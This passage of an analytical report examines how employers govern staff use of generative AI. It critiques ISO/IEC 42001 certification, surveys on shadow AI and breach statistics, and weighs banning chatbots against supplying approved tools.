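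Many of the subcategories under MEASURE suit developers better than employers because they concern test sets and model performance. However, any employer can use the subcategory on documenting risks that it cannot measure. Employees' use of personal chatbots on personal phones belongs near the top of that list.

### Does certification change what people do?

It is unclear how many organisations have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification firm's summary of the yearly worldwide count, lists 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 27001 had 96,709 certificates covering 179,877 sites, and ISO 9001, the quality management standard, had almost 1.5 million. The NIST framework has no certificates, so its use is even harder to estimate.

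Evidence on the effects of certification is weaker than evidence on the number of certified organisations. No published study seems to compare how staff use generative AI in certified and uncertified organisations, or in one organisation before and after certification. This is not surprising, since the standard is three years old and the rules for its auditors are less than two years old. AWS's audit produced no findings, but either a good system or a lenient auditor could explain that.

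Critics argue that management standards reward paperwork. ISO/IEC 42001 is open to this criticism because nearly every clause requires documents or records, and an organisation can meet many of them by writing things down. The company also chooses the scope, may exclude controls, usually knows when the auditor is coming, and pays the auditor's firm. The warning about box-ticking from Mökander and colleagues applies here too. An employer could spend a year preparing for a certificate while its staff kept using personal accounts.

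Defenders can reply that outsiders can only check what is written down. They can also point out that the standard requires organisations to monitor whether controls work and correct them if they don't. Its definition of a control includes the caveat that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". An auditor who took those clauses seriously would not accept a training completion rate as proof of competence, and would ask how the company knows that employees learned anything.

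The reply is convincing about what the standard requires, but it holds only if auditors enforce the clauses on effectiveness as firmly as the clauses on documents, and missing documents are much easier to spot than ineffective controls. An employer can get most of the benefit without a certificate by using ISO/IEC 42001 or the free NIST framework as a checklist. Paying for an audit makes more sense for a company whose customers would otherwise each send their own questionnaire, such as a vendor of AI software. It makes less sense for the freezer company, whose hospital customers are more likely to ask about the freezers than about its use of AI.

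## Whether employees follow the rules

It takes much longer to check whether employees follow an acceptable-use policy than to confirm that the policy exists, because the riskiest breaches happen in personal accounts and on phones that the employer cannot see. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of employees. Depending on the survey, between about a quarter and more than three quarters of respondents say they use AI tools that their employer has not approved.

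### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. At least 1,000 people answered in each country, and the researchers matched the samples to national statistics on age, gender and region as far as they could. About two thirds of respondents had jobs. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, helped pay for the study but did not conduct it.

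Gillespie and colleagues asked employees who use AI how often they had done certain things at work. The table gives percentages of those employees.

| Conduct at work | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines | 56 | 13 | 31 |
| Put company information into a public AI tool | 52 | 14 | 34 |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 45 | 16 | 39 |
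| Avoided revealing that they had used AI | 39 | 19 | 42 |

People usually quote two figures from this survey: 44 per cent had broken their employer's rules on AI, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing their use. Both are the sum of the last two columns, so they include people who did it rarely, perhaps once. They also exclude the 27 per cent of employees who never use AI at work. Of all employees, about 32 per cent had broken a rule (0.44 × 0.73), and about 23 per cent had done so at least sometimes. Hiding AI use is a breach only if the employer requires disclosure, and employees usually don't have to disclose minor uses such as tidying an email.

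The 44 per cent could also be too low. In the same survey, 56 per cent had used AI without knowing whether their employer allowed it, and only about two in five said their employer had a policy on generative AI, so many people could not have known whether they were breaking a rule. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that some respondents concealed bad conduct, although the survey was anonymous. Sixty-three per cent had seen or heard of other people using AI inappropriately, but that doesn't show how many people misused it, because nine members of a team of ten could all be reporting the same colleague.

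### Why other surveys give different figures

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cited a higher figure when it warned about shadow AI on 7 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the figure came from Microsoft research in which 71 per cent of UK employees had used unapproved AI tools. According to Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, the polling company Censuswide questioned 2,003 UK employees in October 2025. The 71 per cent had used an unapproved consumer tool at work at some time, and 51 per cent did so every week. Workplace Insight's *Most people now use unapproved AI tools despite security and privacy risks* describes the larger group as people who had "used or tried" such tools, so it would include someone who tried one once in 2023.

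Microsoft sells the approved alternative, and its announcement of the results recommends "enterprise-grade AI". This commercial interest gave the company a reason to lead with the larger number, but it doesn't mean the count is wrong.

Thomson Reuters, which has a commercial interest because it sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants, surveyed 1,816 professionals in 62 countries in March and April 2026, according to LegalTech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) found that 34 per cent use AI tools their organisation hasn't sanctioned. Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026) gives the survey's figure for government professionals as 27 per cent, but not how many answered. If 150 did, for example, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, as large as the gap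 between the two figures.

If the gap is real, it may be because government staff use AI less. In the Melbourne survey, government was among the three sectors where the fewest employees used AI at work. Gillespie and colleagues found no difference between industries in inappropriate use after accounting for how often people used AI.

The lowest and highest figures also come from vendors' surveys. In a survey of 500 cybersecurity professionals by the security company Mindgard, reported in SC UK's *Research*, 24 per cent used AI through personal accounts or unapproved browser extensions. In a 2025 survey by the software company WalkMe, cited in the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Spotlight Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, 78 per cent of employees admitted using unapproved tools. Canale and Soulis quote the same percentage from a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, but that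 figure is a share of only those who already used AI. Since 75 per cent of the knowledge workers in that study used AI, the share of all knowledge workers was about 59 per cent.

A single workforce can produce most of this range. Suppose the freezer company questions its 1,000 employees, and all of them answer honestly.

| Employees who | Number | What a survey could report |
|---|---|---|
| have used AI for work | 800 | 80 per cent use AI |
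| have ever used a personal account for it | 600 | 60 per cent of staff, or 75 per cent of AI users, have used unapproved tools |
| do so every week | 250 | 25 per cent regularly use unapproved tools |
| do so despite knowing of a rule against it | 120 | 12 per cent knowingly break the rules |

Only the last row measures disobedience. Surveys of unapproved tools usually count people in the second or third row, including staff whose employer has no rule and no approved tool. In Microsoft's survey, 28 per cent said their company offered no approved option. Use of public tools is an even less precise measure, because some employers permit it. More than half the respondents in the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) used publicly available tools, but they were not necessarily all breaking a rule.

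### Do people behave better where there are rules?

In the Melbourne survey, employees were more likely to have uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public tools if their organisation had rules on generative AI. The figure was 67 per cent among those who said their organisation had banned generative AI, 56 per cent where there was a policy on it, 38 per cent among people unsure whether there was one, and 33 per cent where there was none. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that bans may be ineffective and that a policy alone does not guarantee compliance.

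These figures support the second conclusion but not the first, because the survey covered only people who use AI. Under a ban, most of those people are breaking the rule, and the colleagues who obey it are not counted. Suppose one company bans generative AI and 100 of its 1,000 staff use it anyway, while another has no policy and 700 of its 1,000 staff use it. At the survey's rates of 67% under a ban and 33% with no policy, 67 people at the first company and 231 at the second would have uploaded something they shouldn't. The ban would have prevented more than two thirds of the uploads, but the survey would show a higher upload rate at the company with the ban.

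Policies may also be more common where the risk is greater. Employees in information technology, finance and media use AI most, and their employers have the most reason to write rules. Some companies write a policy because of an earlier leak. Employees who have read a policy are also more likely to recognise that information they pasted into an AI tool, such as sales figures, was sensitive.

Gillespie and colleagues found a similar result for training. After adjusting for how often people used AI, 63 per cent of employees with AI training reported inappropriate or complacent use, against 46 per cent of those without. But more of the trained employees checked AI carefully most or all of the time (53 per cent against 40 per cent). The researchers suggest that trained employees may trust AI too much, may have formed habits before the rules arrived, or may feel entitled to decide for themselves.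 The measure of complacent use also includes putting less effort into a task because AI can do it, which may be an intended result of a prompting course. The difference is small, since training accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation between people.

### The Regensburg survey

*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what policies contain and what employees know. The researchers, from the University of Regensburg in Germany, surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. The paper appeared in August 2026, but the answers date from about early 2024, when ChatGPT Enterprise was five months old and the Team plan had existed for less than a month. The sample skews young and technical, with 174 respondents under 35 and 75 working in IT.

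Of the 224 people, 121 said their employer had no restrictions on ChatGPT or that they knew of none. The other 103 could select several kinds of rule.

| Rule at work | People, of 103 |
|---|---|
| Remove identifying details from inputs | 47 |
| Never enter personal information | 43 |
| Use only documents up to a certain confidentiality tier | 41 |
| Limits on sharing what ChatGPT produces | 36 |
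| Only certain departments or people may use it | 33 |
| Training or awareness measures before access | 12 |
| Other restrictions | 13 |

Data rules were the most common even in this early period, and fewer than one in eight of these employees had to complete training first.

The researchers then asked respondents to mark eleven statements drawn from OpenAI's privacy policy as true, wrong or unsure. On average, respondents judged only 36 per cent correctly. According to the researchers, 90 per cent wrongly believed that the policy guaranteed to anonymise their personal information, but that group may include people who didn't know, because the scoring treated "unsure" as a wrong answer. The scoring was also rather literal. Respondents were marked wrong for thinking that OpenAI undertakes to keep its communication channels secure, which its policy does not explicitly promise.

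People whose employer had a policy scored slightly higher, averaging 39 per cent against 34 per cent for those without one, a difference of about half a question out of eleven (β = .15). The coefficient β gives the size of an association in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results are spread, so that effects measured on different scales can be compared. People with a policy also used ChatGPT for more kinds of task, on average 3.3 of those listed in the questionnaire against 2.7 (β = .23).

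Nirschl and colleagues write that policies "enhance" knowledge and encourage more varied use. But they surveyed everyone once and did not decide who got a policy, so they can show only that these things occur together. As they acknowledge, a company that cares about privacy may both write rules and hire people who read privacy policies. Varied use could also lead employees to learn about a policy. Someone who uses ChatGPT for five kinds of work is more likely to come across the policy than someone who uses it for one, and the survey counted a policy only if the employee knew about it. Only a randomised trial, like one an employer could use to test training, would show whether the policy made the difference.

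There are also statistical reasons for caution. The main model misses four of the five thresholds for good fit that the researchers set, although its coefficients are the same size as the simple correlations. The researchers also report that privacy worries reduced use only among people without a policy, and infer that rules replace personal judgement. The correlation between privacy worries and frequency of use was −.23 without a policy and −.01 with one. With groups of 121 and 103 people, a standard test of the difference between these correlations gives a value of about 1.65, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance could explain the difference.

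The larger omission for employers is that the study did not measure compliance. It links rules to knowledge and to variety of use, but did not ask whether the 47 people told to remove identifying details did so. The researchers' advice to make training compulsory for everyone may be sound, but it does not come from their results, since only 12 respondents worked under such a requirement and the type of policy made no clear difference.

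### Rules that staff do not know

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes a software organisation where ignorance of the AI policy seems a bigger problem than defiance of it. A member of staff interviewed colleagues from eleven teams by video call between July and September 2026. Of the 65 people asked about the company's AI policy, 41 knew of none, 18 knew there was one but were unclear on the details, and 6 said they knew and followed it. Of the 36 who used AI most often, 31 either knew of no policy or were unclear on its details.

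Those six are a poor measure of compliance. The form had no option for people who knew the policy and ignored it, and few would admit that to a colleague on a call their employer had commissioned. The interviewer also spoke only to people who were available and willing. Verì leaves open whether the policy covered all of these teams, so some of the 41 may have been right that they had none. The interviews suggest that employers should ask staff to state the rule before asking whether they follow it.

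### Secret use under a ban

For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2026), Cha, Jackson and colleagues interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals in 2024 and early 2025. Eight worked at companies that banned all generative AI, and five of them said they used it secretly. Three interviewees used it on their own laptops instead of company equipment. One interviewee, to whom other employees sometimes reported, had knowingly overlooked colleagues' use.

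With five out of eight, the true rate could be between about 25 and 90 per cent. These interviewees also had an unusually strong reason to break the rule, because generative AI let them do things that inaccessible software made slow or impossible, such as following a meeting's written chat while people waited for them to reply. Most employees under a ban give up only convenience, so a smaller share of them probably use generative AI in secret.

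The interviews are better evidence of how people conceal AI use. One interviewee, whose company allowed some models, deliberately described a project to the employer in general terms, fearing that a full account would bring restrictions. The description was accurate but incomplete, so a review of AI use that relies on the employee's own form would not have caught the omission.

Employers can get a more honest figure by using randomised response, a method from research on sensitive subjects. Each employee tosses a coin in private, answers yes if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether she put confidential data into a personal account in the past month. Nobody can tell from a yes whether she broke the rules. If 620 of 1,000 employees answer yes, about 500 of those answers come from the coin. That leaves about 120 among the 500 or so who answered truthfully, or 24 per cent. The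 margin of error is about six percentage points either way, compared with under three for a direct question, but employees have less reason to lie.

### What breach and scanning figures can show

Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 breach study by IBM, which sells security products. In that study, one in five organisations had suffered a breach involving shadow AI (unapproved AI use), breaches cost organisations with high levels of shadow AI $670,000 more on average, and only 37 per cent of organisations had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use.

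IBM's one-in-five figure for shadow AI covers only organisations that had suffered a breach, so it does not mean that shadow AI harms one company in five. If one company in twenty has a breach in a given year, for example, one in five of those is one company in a hundred. Butler cites IBM research for a different claim that is easy to confuse with this one, that one in five UK companies had experienced a data leak tied to generative AI.

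The two groups of companies behind the $670,000 difference probably differ in more than their use of AI. A company that doesn't know which chatbots its staff use may not know where its customer data is either, and would take longer to contain any breach. The figure suggests that breaches cost more at companies with shadow AI, but it can't be used to estimate how much the freezer company would save by buying AI controls. Even if shadow AI caused the whole difference, a company with one breach every twenty years would lose an average of $33,500 a year to it, though the sum would be higher if shadow AI also made breaches more frequent.

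Vendors of prompt scanners have records of what employees typed, which is in principle better than asking them. But the records cover only the vendors' customers and the devices being scanned, and the vendors decide what counts as sensitive. Vendors may also count alarms instead of breaches. In the earlier illustration, where most alarms were false, a vendor reporting flagged prompts would publish a rate of 6.7 per cent when the true rate was 2 per cent. Such figures are most useful for tracking one company over time with the same settings.

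Headlines add to the confusion. *Shadow AI triples in a year*, from the IT services company Nasstar, says that 45 per cent of employees use unapproved tools. But the text below the headline cites Verizon's 2026 breach report as finding that 45 per cent regularly use AI tools on work devices, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. If that figure includes approved tools, it could have tripled partly because employers gave their staff approved chatbots.

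### The case for supplying tools

Most advisers now recommend giving staff an approved tool. David Chismon, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer for architecture, wants employers to talk openly with staff about the tools they want, according to Infosecurity Magazine. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports that the agency also blames unclear or overly restrictive policies for shadow AI. David Kuo, an executive director at the American bank Wells Fargo, argues against blocking AI in Communications of the ACM's *The Real Significant Threat of Shadow AI* because people will find ways round it. Nirschl and colleagues fear that staff who lose ChatGPT will move to unvetted tools. Butler makes the same case for government, but would combine approved tools with network controls.

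The argument for providing an approved tool instead of banning AI is plausible, because an approved tool removes an honest employee's main reason to use an unapproved one and gives the employer a contract and logs. But the evidence is weaker than the agreement on this point suggests. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves the risk almost unchanged, but such a model depends on assumptions about how people respond to a ban. In Microsoft's survey, the most common reason for using a consumer tool was being used to it at home (41 per cent), ahead of having no approved option, and buying licences would not by itself change that habit.

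Employees do not always use the AI tools their employer provides. Wagman and colleagues found small but growing use of Argonne National Laboratory's private chatbot in its first eight months, and did not measure whether staff used public chatbots less. At one company in the interviews by Cha and colleagues, the in-house chatbot did not work for a blind employee, so that employee effectively had no approved tool. In the interviews with Australian infrastructure operators, informal use continued after official tools became available.

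### The case for a ban

Samsung, Apple and JPMorgan restricted employees' use of generative AI in 2023, when employers had no secure alternative. A ban is easy to understand, whereas rules about which tools can be used with which tier of data require judgement each time. A ban also stops casual use by people who wouldn't bother to get around it on a personal laptop. One Australian operator credited early blocking with keeping out unapproved AI, as far as it could tell.

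Fear of punishment may work better in some professions than in others. Artificial Lawyer, in *AI Adoption Often Slow + Chaotic, TR Survey Finds* (2026), doubted that many lawyers at major organisations use unapproved AI for client work, because getting caught would in effect mean immediate dismissal. This could be consistent with the 34 per cent in the Thomson Reuters survey, which covers several professions and any work use. But lawyers who would lose their jobs if caught are also unlikely to admit it to a journalist.

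Whether it is safer to ban chatbots or supply one depends on how many people would evade a ban and how many would keep using their personal accounts after the employer supplied a tool. Nobody has measured either rate well. Suppose 100 of the freezer company's 1,000 employees would evade a ban, and 700 would use AI if the company supplied a chatbot. If 10 per cent of those 700 still used personal accounts for confidential work, that would be 70 people, and supplying the tool would be safer. At 20 per cent it would be 140 people, and the ban would be safer, although 600 people would lose a useful tool. The two options are equally safe at about 14 per cent. An employer could estimate both rates by running the coin-toss survey before and after a pilot in a few departments.

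### When a ban is reasonable

A ban makes most sense when it is narrow and a single disclosure would do lasting harm. A hospital cannot use a contract to get patient records back once someone has pasted them into a consumer chatbot account. Employers can also reasonably ban a particular product with known weaknesses, as some did with the agent OpenClaw, because staff can do the same work with another tool.

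A general ban is easier to justify for a short time, while the employer negotiates a contract or corrects old file permissions, but it needs an end date. Samsung called its ban on outside tools temporary, but it lasted about three years.

A power grid operator can block AI services in a control room where staff leave their phones outside. In an ordinary office, banning AI without offering an alternative mostly leads staff to use it on their phones, where the employer cannot log it. Employers should also give staff a way to get exceptions, particularly disabled staff who rely on AI for tasks that their colleagues can do without it.

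A ban can also discourage people from reporting mistakes, because someone who pastes the wrong file into a chatbot must then admit to using the chatbot as well as to the disclosure. An employer that bans chatbots should therefore promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an accidental disclosure, including one made to a forbidden tool.
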